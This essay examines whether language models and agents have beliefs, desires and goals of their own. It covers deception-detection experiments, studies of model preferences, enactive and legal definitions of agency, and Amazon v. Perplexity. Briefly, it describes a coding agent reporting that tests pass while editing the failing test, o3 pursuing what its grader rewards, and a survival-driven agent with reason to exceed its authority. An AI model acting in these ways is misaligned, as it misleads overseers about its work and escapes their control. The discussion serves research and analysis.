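A language model's answer to a question can change with the wording of the prompt, whereas a person who believes something will usually say so to anyone with a right to ask. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, such as winning at chess in one conversation and writing a poem in another. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation, and the model doesn't always say what it believes.

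Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe experiments that help choose between these replies. They wanted clear examples of models lying, but often couldn't tell a lie from a performance or a change of belief.

In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the prompt describes the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. An incident has occurred that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but it also wrote that it snapped to attention with adrenaline coursing through its veins, which looks more like fiction than deceit. When the researchers told models to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models almost always stopped playing the character. When asked what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, Gemini very often answered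 AI safety researcher or machine learning engineer.

Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. This time, asking it to stop role-playing didn't usually make it identify as Gemini again, though strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes did. The effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" or named a much less plausible character. The researchers therefore conclude that the plain statement probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, rather than merely giving it an instruction to obey.

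Each of the two replies to instability fits one of these cases. The secret service agent's claims varied while the model's view of its own identity stayed the same. The supposed Qwen seems to have had a different belief from other instances of Gemini. Neither reply works for every prompt, so anyone attributing a belief has to check whether it persists when the model stops playing the part. Dung and Thormann (2026) add that researchers use the vocabulary of role-play in different and possibly contradictory ways, so "it was only role-playing" may not rule out much until somebody defines role-playing.

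Smith and colleagues also explain why such cases are harder with models than with animals. We can often infer a belief, a desire or an action if we know the other two. When a dog creeps towards an unattended sandwich, we know it wants food, so we can infer that it believes nobody is watching. With a language model, we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires. In a pure conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, so if it contradicts itself, no separate behaviour shows which statement it believed. A coding agent provides more evidence because it does more than make statements. If it reports that all the tests pass and then edits the one that fails, the edit is evidence against the report.

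Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take up the difficulty about desires in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), where they approach chatbots as interpretationists. One obvious candidate for what a chatbot wants is to predict the next token, since the first stage of training rewards that. Smith and colleagues compare this kind of answer to saying that every animal wants to maximize its genetic fitness, which describes what shaped the animal but not necessarily what it pursues. A desire to help the user predicts far more of what a chat assistant does, including its questions about unclear requests. But a desire to please the user predicts most of the same behaviour, and almost any reply could count as an attempt to please somebody. To tell these two desires apart, we need cases in which the helpful answer is unwelcome.

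Some uncertainty would remain even then, as it does with people. If you tell a colleague that you left your keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether you believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, but we still credit you with a belief.

### Whether models have coherent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests desires on a larger scale. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility function to the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model should choose x over y with probability

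P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y on average and both variances are 0.25, for instance, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

A system with no real preferences would fit such a formula badly, since it would often choose x over y, y over z and z over x. Choosing at random between each pair of three outcomes produces such a cycle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles less than 1% of the time in the largest models, and the formula fitted better as models became more capable. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

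Other studies found that such preferences shift with how the choice is presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the values leading models express vary greatly with the format of the question. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) examines choices between job applicants and between colours, and finds that the order of the options strongly affects them. Models tended to favour the first option when all the options were good, and later ones when the options were worse.

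These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because averaging over both orders removes much of the effect of position. Suppose a model chooses x 90% of the time when x comes first and 30% when it comes second. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for x, although in any single conversation the order matters more than the outcome. A good fit therefore shows that a model's choices are coherent on average, but predicting its choice on a particular prompt requires knowing how far it strays from that average. Forced choices also hide indifference. This matters for the trade-offs between lives, because a model that would otherwise decline to rank nationalities has to pick one.

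Choosing a description of an outcome is also different from wanting that outcome. On Stalnaker's definition, a desire tends to bring about its object, but GPT-4o's answer of "A" doesn't affect anyone in Japan or America. To find out whether the model has the desire, we would have to give it tools and see whether it works towards the outcome when nobody has asked it to choose.

Some people might still require more for a desire. *AI Wellbeing* cites Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and finding it genuinely attractive. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, without enjoying the music or hoping to hear anything. His stable disposition predicts his behaviour very well, but it seems odd to say he wants the radios on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it reaches the action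 by reasoning from its basic goals. By that standard, the party planner in Smallville wanted to invite its neighbours, while a model that favours whichever applicant comes first is more like the man with the radios.

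## Definitions that require goals of the system's own

The party planner in Smallville wanted a party because researchers had written that desire into its description. On most theories of desire, it doesn't matter where a desire comes from. But the most demanding definitions of agency require a system's goals to be its own, and hardly any AI system meets them. "Own" can mean that the goal started inside the system, or that the system itself has something at stake in reaching it. People arguing about AI often switch between these meanings, although a goal could be a system's own in either sense without being so in the other.

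### What a bacterium has

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed the definitions then in use, including Franklin and Graesser's, in *Defining Agency* (2009) and objected that most left words like "action" and "goal" unexplained. The definitions shared the idea of a system doing something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they derived three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three.

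The bacterium is an individual because it makes its own boundary. Its metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that the metabolism needs. A table, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody finds grouping them useful. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots are usually units in a similar way to the workplace, because a frame holds the parts together and a designer has some idea of what the whole is for. They argue that if an observer has to draw an agent's boundary, we must explain what makes the observer an individual, and so on without end. But this shows only that something has to draw its own boundary. If humans do, the regress stops with them, and they can draw the boundaries of robots.

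Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. A cell acts when it pumps ions across its membrane, but not when it bursts because water floods in. Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that the source of energy can distinguish such cases, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind yet steers to its target with small wing movements. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had used a soaring bird as an example of behaviour that isn't active. The source must also be the whole system, not an isolated part. This seems to rule out the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which start inside the body but aren't something the patient does.

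Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by its own norms. The argument that a bacterium has such norms starts from the fact that it exists only as long as its metabolism keeps rebuilding it. Some chemicals support this process and others stop it, such as a poison that breaks down the membrane, so they are good or bad for the bacterium regardless of what a biologist wants from it. If it swims towards a chemical that resembles sugar but doesn't feed it, it makes a mistake by its own standard. A thermostat that lets the room go cold makes a mistake only by our standard, because its continued existence doesn't depend on keeping the room warm.

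This idea belongs to enactive theory, a school of cognitive science that explains minds through the activity of living bodies. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett traces it to the philosopher Hans Jonas and a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela, and finds a troublesome ambiguity in how enactive theorists define value and norms. It is easy to move from "sugar keeps the bacterium going" to "sugar matters to the bacterium" without justifying the step. The definition requires a system to both keep itself going and regulate. This excludes a candle flame, which keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it but doesn't regulate anything, and a thermostat, which only regulates. Defenders of the definition still have to explain why the combination creates a norm when neither part does.

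Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, report a different criticism by McGregor, who found the definition hard to formalize and preferred to judge systems from outside, by the intentional stance. They answer that predicting what a system does isn't the same as finding the mechanism that starts its actions. But they treat how an action starts and how a boundary is made as separate problems, so on their account a machine could start its own actions inside a boundary that an engineer drew.

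### ChatGPT and the three conditions

Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that ChatGPT fails individuality and normativity outright and interactional asymmetry in part.

A language model does not meet the individuality condition because people build it and keep it running, and its own activity contributes nothing to this. A conversation doesn't change the network's weights. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text being processed, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

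ChatGPT fails the normativity condition because its existence is never at risk, even when it gives a bad answer. Engineers chose the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and it plays no part in the finished system's operation. Barandiaran and Almendros see a symptom of this in language models, which can often find their own mistakes when asked but otherwise miss them. The symptom has largely disappeared in coding agents. Codex, for example, reads the results of a failed test and tries another fix without a reminder. The main argument still applies, because Codex will go on existing whether or not the tests pass.

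It is less clear whether ChatGPT meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts it, and it then follows a fixed, though partly random, path to the next output. However, its output also becomes part of its input, so it partly changes the conditions that determine what it produces next. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning and tools strengthen this effect.

They compare the bare model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. The comparison favours language-model agents more than their conclusion does, because Leonard's notes restore some of the agency he lost to amnesia. They could reply that Leonard's living body meets the three conditions without any notes.

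Their account doesn't strictly require a body. They describe a person as a network of habits that sustain one another. For example, writing strengthens a philosopher's habit of writing, and the struggle to get a sentence right serves an identity that metabolism doesn't explain. The 2009 paper doesn't restrict agency to living things either. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk stresses that the 2009 paper's conditions never mention being alive, and uses the enactive approach to argue that groups and combinations of humans and machines can be autonomous agents. So not being alive isn't enough to rule out a coding agent.

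### A coding agent with memory, tools and a wallet

By late 2026, interactional asymmetry is the easiest of the conditions for software to meet. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agentic systems as persistent and autonomous, meaning that they decide when to act and don't only respond to requests. *The second half of harness design* (2026) cites reports of always-on agents from xAI and OpenAI that have their own cloud computers. Somebody has usually told such an agent to watch for faults, but it could find one and start repairing it without a new prompt.

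Memory makes an AI system more of an individual. Suppose a coding agent keeps notes on how to work in a particular codebase, follows them, and revises them when they turn out to be wrong. Two identical copies that start on different projects will come to work differently, and each will be partly a product of its own past activity, as a person with habits is. This weakens the argument that nothing ChatGPT does affects ChatGPT. But the notes don't keep the agent in existence, because the company's servers would still run the same model if someone deleted the notes.

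Normativity remains the main obstacle, and an imaginary case shows what would remove it. *The second half of harness design* also cites a report on agents with their own email, phone and wallet. Suppose one of them had to earn the money for its computing, and its provider would delete it when the money ran out. Some jobs would then be good for the agent and others bad, much as sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad for it. If the agent chose its jobs on that basis, it would come close to meeting all three conditions.

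Some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores, so the provider's ability to restore the agent from a backup is a weak objection. A better objection is that the agent only pays others to maintain it, whereas a bacterium maintains itself through its own chemistry. It is unclear how much this matters, because the payments sustain the activity that earns them, and people also pay others for food and medical care.

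Codex does not need money to survive, so the verdict on ChatGPT also applies to it, though on narrower grounds. There is good reason to keep it that way, because Ferreira requires that a system acting on someone's behalf stay answerable to explicit authority and scope, and an agent that needed money to survive would have a reason to exceed both.

### "Agentic" and "agentive"

In *Critique of Agent Model*, Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) call a system agentic if its competence lies in workflows that engineers have built, and agentive if its capabilities arise from its own internal organization. They do not mention survival in drawing this distinction. They argue that genuine agency requires internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning.

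Codex, taken as a language model in a scaffold, does poorly by this standard. The user sets its goal in a request, and standing instructions specify what sort of assistant it should be. The scaffold controls when the model is called again, and the model's weights don't change as it works. Only decision-making takes place largely inside the model. In a note posted with *Critique of Agent Model*, Deng wrote that better agents will come from "models that can harness themselves", not from better harnesses.

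Xing and colleagues also propose a design for an agentive system, the Goal-Identity-Configurator. It divides large goals into smaller ones, has an identity that changes with experience, and reasons by simulating events in a separately trained world model. A learned component, the configurator, regulates the rest of the system. The system would also keep learning after its release. In a passage that Downes (2026) quotes, the agent does this by updating its parameters from real interactions and by training on imaginary ones that it generates with its world model.

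A goal stored inside a system can still come from outside it. Engineers could train the goal "keep this company's software working" into a network's weights. The network could then divide that goal into smaller ones with no outside program telling it to, but the company would still have chosen the original goal. Xing and colleagues want agentive systems to remain under human oversight, so they can hardly require goals that are wholly independent of humans. A system can therefore meet their definition but not the 2009 one, or the reverse. A bacterium sustains itself but doesn't train on imaginary experience, while a finished Goal-Identity-Configurator could meet all five of Xing and colleagues' requirements on servers that a company maintains.

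The distinction also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, as Abel and colleagues would expect. If "Codex" means the model together with its scaffold, then the loop, the instructions and the memory files are already inside the system. The remaining contrast is between structure that programmers wrote and structure that a network learned. This matters to Xing and colleagues, who want systems that can cope with an open world, because a written workflow handles only the kinds of case its author foresaw. It is less clear why it should matter for whether something is an agent at all, since a person who follows someone else's checklist is still acting.

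### Agents whose goals come from training

Other philosophers don't require a system to maintain itself. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and that supervised learning, which is learning from examples with correct answers, does not. Butlin grants that systems trained by either method meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because they have learned to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, the value of what it leads to.

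AlphaGo's first network learned by imitation to match expert moves one position at a time. A copy of that network then learned through self-play to favour moves that led to a win, perhaps a hundred moves later. On Butlin's account, only the copy is an agent, even though both networks choose a move in a single pass and would often choose the same one.

A plain language model belongs in the same category as the first Go network, because its training compares each predicted token with the one that follows. A coding agent whose training rewarded finished tasks belongs in the other category. Chat assistants are harder to classify because it depends on what human raters scored. Scoring whole conversations would reward a question that helps three messages later, while scoring single replies would not reward that later benefit.

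If a system's goals depend on its training history, a network identical to AlphaGo but produced by a random process would not have the goal of winning, because it was never rewarded for winning, even though it would play exactly as well. Anyone who thinks the two networks must have the same goals will prefer a definition based on present behaviour or internal structure. One could also rate agency on several dimensions, such as planning, autonomy and the power to bring things about, and let the source of a system's goals affect only one of those ratings.

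List treats intentional agency as one of three requirements for free will, along with alternative possibilities and control. A system has control if its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. He judges whether an AI system meets these requirements much as we would for a person, by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. On his account, free will doesn't require indeterminism or unpredictability.

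An agent can also have alternatives while holding firm values. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. A chat assistant that reliably refuses to help with a poisoning might have the option of complying in the same sense.

List's conditions don't require an agent to have controlled where its values came from. A judge who distinguishes a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker doesn't ask whether the criminal controlled everything that formed his character. If responsibility required that, nobody would be responsible for anything. List concludes that an AI system that meets the three conditions has free will in a practically useful sense, and that this idea is much less far-fetched than people tend to expect. He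 doesn't try to settle whether any current system meets them.

Some authors whom List cites do take a position on that. Martela argues that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". Farnsworth thinks the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is that they aren't "Kantian wholes", a term for things, such as organisms, whose parts exist for and by means of one another. That is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues require, so the dispute over self-maintenance also arises in the debate about free will.

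### Can a goal be both given and one's own?

Western University's *We the Doomers* gives a common reason for doubting AI agency: an artificial agent's goal has always come from outside. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) likewise reports that no existing software agent sets its own goals without some overall goal that its developers determined in advance. Spelled out, the argument runs:

- A goal is a system's own only if nothing outside the system gave it that goal.
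- Designers, trainers or users gave AI systems all the goals they have.
- Therefore, AI systems have no goals of their own.

The claim that a goal from outside can't be a system's own is too strong, because it would mean that people have few goals of their own or none. Evolution gave us hunger and the desire for company, and families and schools gave most of us our manners, our ambitions and often our religion.

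A child whose parents planned a musical career for them from the start can come to love the violin as much as one who discovered it by chance, and we wouldn't say that the love belongs to the parents. So even though a company that trains a model has intentions and evolution has none, that difference doesn't seem enough to show that the model's goals are not its own.

AI systems also have some goals that nobody gave them. Nobody wanted GPT-OSS-20B to collect useless keys in a maze, and nobody at OpenAI set out to make o3 pursue what its grader rewards. If a goal were a system's own whenever no outsider intended it, a training run that went wrong would produce more of an agent than one that succeeded. That is implausible, which suggests that a goal's origin is the wrong test of whether it is the system's own.

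*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) takes a middle position. Agents begin with goals they were given but can develop new ones while pursuing them, and these new goals lend their actions some authenticity. For example, a coding agent that sets out to fix one bug may decide that the project needs better tests. To check whether the tests are only a means to the fix, we can withdraw the original request and see whether the agent keeps working on them. If it does, the new goal no longer depends on the old one. Similarly, people may take a job for the money and end up caring about the work. In Ohmura and colleagues' terms, an agent with an independent goal like this would be goal-generating, a level above goal-directedness and goal-switching. It would still be below agent-determinism, the level they say philosophers usually assume when they discuss morality and free will.

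The best reply for those who deny that AI systems have goals of their own is to stop relying on where goals come from. Barandiaran and colleagues already do this, allowing in a footnote that an agent may depend heavily on evolution and on a community of other agents to become what it is. Hunger is a person's own because of its present role, since someone who never acts on it will die. Codex loses nothing if it fails to fix a bug. This difference remains even though evolution and upbringing shape people's goals.

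The best counterargument is that having our survival at stake doesn't determine which goals we consider most our own. A hunger striker risks death for a cause, and few goals belong more clearly to the person who has them. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that the strike preserves the striker's identity, the network of habits and commitments that makes someone that person. But if a network of commitments is enough, metabolism isn't essential, and a software agent could in principle have such a network. Its actions would have to help maintain its commitments, and the agent would have to cease to exist if it lost them.

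Current systems are a long way from that. People can reject much of what they grew up with, but they do so slowly and with difficulty, guided by other values they also acquired somewhere. With one sentence, a user can replace nearly everything Codex is trying to do. This, and how little Codex has at stake, are better reasons to deny that it has goals of its own than the fact that its goals came from someone else.

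### The seven systems

The verdict on whether the chat assistant meets the self-maintenance definition comes from *Transforming Agency*, and the verdict on the Go network comes from Butlin's general rule. The other verdicts are estimates. The List column assumes that beliefs and desires explain a system's behaviour about as well as interpretationists would say.

| System | Sustains itself by its own norms (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Agentive (Xing and colleagues) | Learned from what its outputs lead to (Butlin) | Free will (List) |
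|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No, because it didn't learn | No |
| AlphaGo's policy network | No | No | Yes | Doubtful, and at most within a game |
| Driverless car | No | No, because the passenger sets the goal | If reinforcement learning shaped its driving | Arguably |
| Plain language model | No | No | No | No, for lack of lasting desires |
| Chat assistant | No | No | If training rewarded the later effects of its replies | Possibly |
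| Coding agent | No, though it may start its own actions | No, because much of the structure is in the scaffold | Yes, if training rewarded finished tasks | Probably |
| Group of agents | No | No, if engineers designed the division of labour | Only if its members trained together | Possibly, if there is a shared plan |

The group might meet the self-maintenance condition if we included the people who run it, pay for its computing and depend on its work. A company made up of humans and AI agents acts to keep itself in business, and it can fail. Tomczyk's argument is about such systems, which contain humans but are not themselves human. But the company would probably meet the conditions without the AI agents, so its agency is little evidence that the software is an agent.

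## Working definitions in industry, policy and law

Engineers, governance researchers and lawmakers have written definitions that avoid the question of when a goal is a system's own. Philosophers disagree about that question, and a developer describing a product or a judge deciding a case can't wait for them to settle it. These definitions classify the same systems differently, mostly because they serve different purposes.

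### Tools in a loop

Willison settled on defining an agent as a language model that calls tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The results of each call must go back to the model so that it can choose the next one, and the goal usually comes from the user. Hannah Moran of Anthropic gave almost the same definition at a developer conference in May 2025. By Willison's account, speakers there had used the word "agents" dozens of times without defining it. The AI company Mistral described agents as autonomous systems that plan and carry out steps, which Willison reduced to a prompt and a bundle of tools running in a loop.

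In an October 2025 press pack, OpenAI defined an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". A thermostat keeps a room warm for its owner without supervision, so it seems to meet this definition.

The tools-in-a-loop definition excludes thermostats only because they contain no language model. It also excludes a driverless car that plans every manoeuvre, unless a language model does the driving, so it can't be used to compare different kinds of machine. It is useful to programmers because they can check whether a system meets it by reading the code.

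The loop definition is also little help in counting agents. Willison quotes Boris Mann's remark that "11 AI agents" is a meaningless phrase, much like saying you have 11 browser tabs open. Anyone can start another loop, and the number of loops is a poor measure of how much work they do.

Antonio Gulli of Google also requires an agent to learn. In his definition, quoted in Language Log's *What makes an AI system an agent?*, an agent receives a goal, gathers information, makes a plan, acts, and then learns from the result. A coding agent that keeps no notes between sessions meets the learning condition only within a session. One reader of the post had once written a program that reordered a shop's stock whenever it fell below a level set by the manager, and asked whether that was an agent. It isn't under Gulli's definition, because it neither plans nor learns. The linguist Mark Liberman replied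 that systems "agentic" in the reader's sense are about as old as computers.

### An email program that becomes an agent

Anthropic's guide *Building Effective Agents*, from December 2024, distinguishes two kinds of system that use language models. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the path through the models and tools. In an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. Anthropic calls both kinds "agentic systems", so a product can be agentic in this sense without being an agent. (Xing and colleagues' contrast between "agentic" and "agentive" is a different one.)

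A program that sorts email can cross the line between them in small steps:

1. The program moves every message from certain addresses to a folder called "Invoices". It contains no language model, and a person wrote all the rules.
2. A language model gives each message one of four labels, and the code moves the message to the matching folder. The model uses some judgement, but it has one fixed job.
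3. The label now also determines what happens next. The code sends invoices to a prompt that extracts the amount owed, and complaints to a prompt that drafts a reply. Anthropic calls this routing and classes it as a workflow.
4. A second call to the model checks each draft, and the first call is repeated until the draft passes. The program now has a loop, but it can only write and check, always in that order, so it is still a workflow.
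5. The model can choose between four tools: search the mailbox, read an attachment, move a message and save a draft. It picks one for each message, the code runs it, and the program goes on to the next message. The model never sees the result, so it can't use it to choose another step.
6. The code returns each result to the model, which goes on choosing tools until it decides that it has dealt with the message. For an invoice, it might search for the original order, find two, read both attachments and draft a question to the supplier. It might file a newsletter straight away.

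At step 6 the program becomes an agent under both Anthropic's definition and Willison's, because the model chooses its actions as the results come in. Nobody wrote either of those sequences of actions, though somebody could have listed them. With four tools and a limit of ten calls, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of ten calls. The model already chose one of four branches at step 3, so step 6 differs in degree, with the model deciding much more of the route.

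*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* similarly distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. Its example of mere execution is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a desired state. The operator may run unattended for a long time, but a developer decided beforehand how it would correct each fault. The paper acknowledges that a trained language model is also a fixed function, but argues that a language-model agent differs because nobody had to list its courses of action or supply a model of the particular task.

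Some systems are hard to place in Anthropic's scheme. The guide's list of workflows includes one in which a central model divides up a task, hands the parts to other models and combines their results. The central model chooses the parts, which sounds like directing its own process. Anthropic's research system follows the same pattern, yet Anthropic calls it a multi-agent system. The best justification for the different labels is that each subagent in the research system runs its own loop, whereas in the workflow, code can fix the order of dividing, delegating and combining.

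### Definitions for governance

Governance researchers care more about what a system could do to people than about how its code is arranged. In 2023, Alan Chan and colleagues named four properties that make an algorithmic system more agentic, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*:

- **Underspecification:** it can reach a goal without being told how.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a human in between.
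- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if it were pursuing a particular objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

Suppose the email program at step 6 can also send replies, and its owner adds a rule that a person must approve each one. The program is still an agent under Anthropic's definition, because the model still chooses the steps. But its impact is much less direct, so Chan and colleagues would consider it less agentic. Their assessment is the relevant one for deciding how closely to supervise the program.

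Later that year, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI defined "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. A system that can play any board game well handles a more complex environment than one that plays only chess. A car that drives itself in some conditions needs less supervision than one that a person must drive continuously. Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness and from having motives of one's own, so a coding agent can be highly agentic without meeting Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions.

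The two lists rate AlphaGo's policy network differently. It scores high on goal-directedness, and its training rewarded moves whose benefits came much later. But it acts in a very simple environment and cannot play the other games that would test its adaptability.

These graded profiles give no yes-or-no verdict, but a catalogue has to include a system or leave it out. The first AI Agent Index used Chan and colleagues' four properties and included 67 systems. The 2025 edition, published early in 2026, included only 30. It assessed agency by autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with an environment and generality, but it also required systems to be significant and available enough to be worth documenting. The drop therefore doesn't mean that there were fewer agents. A little-known coding agent could be missing even if it works just like Codex. The 30 include chat products with agentic tools,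 platforms for business agents, and browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet, which was already the subject of a lawsuit by Amazon.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't define "agent". It regulates "AI systems", and Article 3 sets these conditions:

- The system is machine-based.
- Its designers made it to operate with "varying levels of autonomy".
- It may adapt after deployment, though it doesn't have to.
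- It has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
- Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

The EU AI Act's condition on autonomy is easy to meet. A recital in the Act's preamble describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude systems that work only with full manual involvement, but a system that needs a person's input qualifies if it then produces an output by itself. A chat assistant therefore meets the condition, even if it only responds to prompts.

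The inference requirement excludes more systems. The same recital leaves out those that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as a basic thermostat and the email program at step 1. The program is an AI system from step 2 onwards, so turning it from a workflow into an agent does not change that classification. The Act's requirements depend largely on how a system is used, and a trained filter that rejects job applicants can be subject to stricter requirements than a coding agent.

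The non-binding guidelines also exclude some "classical heuristics" from the definition, such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula. Hubinger and colleagues would call that program an optimiser because it searches using an explicit objective. A network that recognises faces in a single pass does no such search, but it is an AI system under the Act.

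The Act treats a plain language model as an AI model, not as an AI system on its own. The model becomes part of a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface. Agency matters slightly, because a general-purpose model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access are among the criteria for deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

### Electronic agents in American statutes

The US E-SIGN Act, a 2000 law on electronic signatures and contracts, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action, or to respond to electronic records or performances, without review by an individual at the time. Nearly all US states have adopted a similar definition in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act.

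The stock-reordering program meets this definition. The definition requires no planning, learning or discretion, because it is meant to settle whether a contract is valid when no human looked at the order. Under E-SIGN, using an electronic agent doesn't by itself invalidate a contract, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, and the program acquires no rights or duties.

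Newer statutes define artificial intelligence more broadly. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That phrase fits poorly with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because their immediate objective came from another AI agent, though humans had set the wider task. California's 2024 definition and the EU's avoid this problem by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives". Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

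The verdicts below are estimates based on the wording of each definition. They do not take into account that the E-SIGN Act applies only to transactions.

| System | Tools in a loop | AI system under the EU Act | Electronic agent under E-SIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Arguably, if it is electronic |
| AlphaGo's policy network | No | Only as part of a larger program | Arguably, when it plays unsupervised |
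| Driverless car | Only if a language model drives it | Yes | Yes |
| Plain language model | No | Only as part of a larger program | Only if someone uses it to respond without review |
| Chat assistant | No | Yes | Yes, if it answers customers without review |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it works without review |
| Group of agents | Yes, each member | Yes | Yes, while it works without review |

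### Acting on someone's behalf

None of the seven systems is an agent in the common-law sense, which is far older than computing. *Governing AI Agents*, by the law professor Noam Kolt, takes its definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American case law. There, agency is a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal indicates that the agent is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent owes the principal loyalty.

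An estate agent selling a house meets these conditions. Codex seems to come close, because it works on the programmer's behalf and under the programmer's control. But it isn't a legal person, so it can't give legally effective consent or owe anyone a duty. A comment in the *Restatement* applies this to computer programs in general, which it treats as instruments of the people who use them.

If a human assistant with authority to book travel buys a ticket to the wrong city, the employer may be bound by the purchase but may also have a claim against the assistant for breach of duty. If software makes the same mistake, the employer cannot sue the software but might have a claim against the company that supplied it. That company is a legal person and could be the employer's agent if it had agreed to act as one.

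In law, an agent is always the agent of another person. Computer scientists use the word for a system that has some property by itself, such as running tools in a loop. An estate agent who does everything on paper is a client's legal agent without using any software, and a coding agent runs tools in a loop without being anyone's legal agent.

Kolt uses agency law mainly as a source of questions, so he doesn't need AI agents to be legal agents. He imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. Lawyers have long dealt with the questions this raises about authority, information and loyalty, such as whether the agent may use any platform, must report what it is doing, or may delegate the work to other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on systems that act at great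 speed and make decisions nobody can interpret.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit addressed the question of who acts when an AI agent shops for a user. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user tells it to find a product on Amazon, for example, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. This is a nearly standard example of a model using tools in a loop.

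Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction to keep Perplexity's Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The appeals court vacated that order.

The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The court followed an earlier Supreme Court decision in taking "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one. Three conclusions led to the result:

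1. The Assistant can't be the one that accesses Amazon, because the law contemplates access by a person. In the words of the opinion, which McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes at length, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person".
2. Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. Only the user's browser does.
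3. Perplexity doesn't access Amazon by means of the Assistant either. The user does, with the Assistant's help.

The first conclusion attracted the most attention, but it couldn't decide the case. Legally, "whoever" includes companies, so Perplexity could have been the person using the tool. Mike Masnick (2026) points out on Techdirt that the worm Robert Morris released in 1988 wasn't a person either, and Morris was still convicted under the same law. But Morris acted alone, whereas here the court had to choose between the user and Perplexity.

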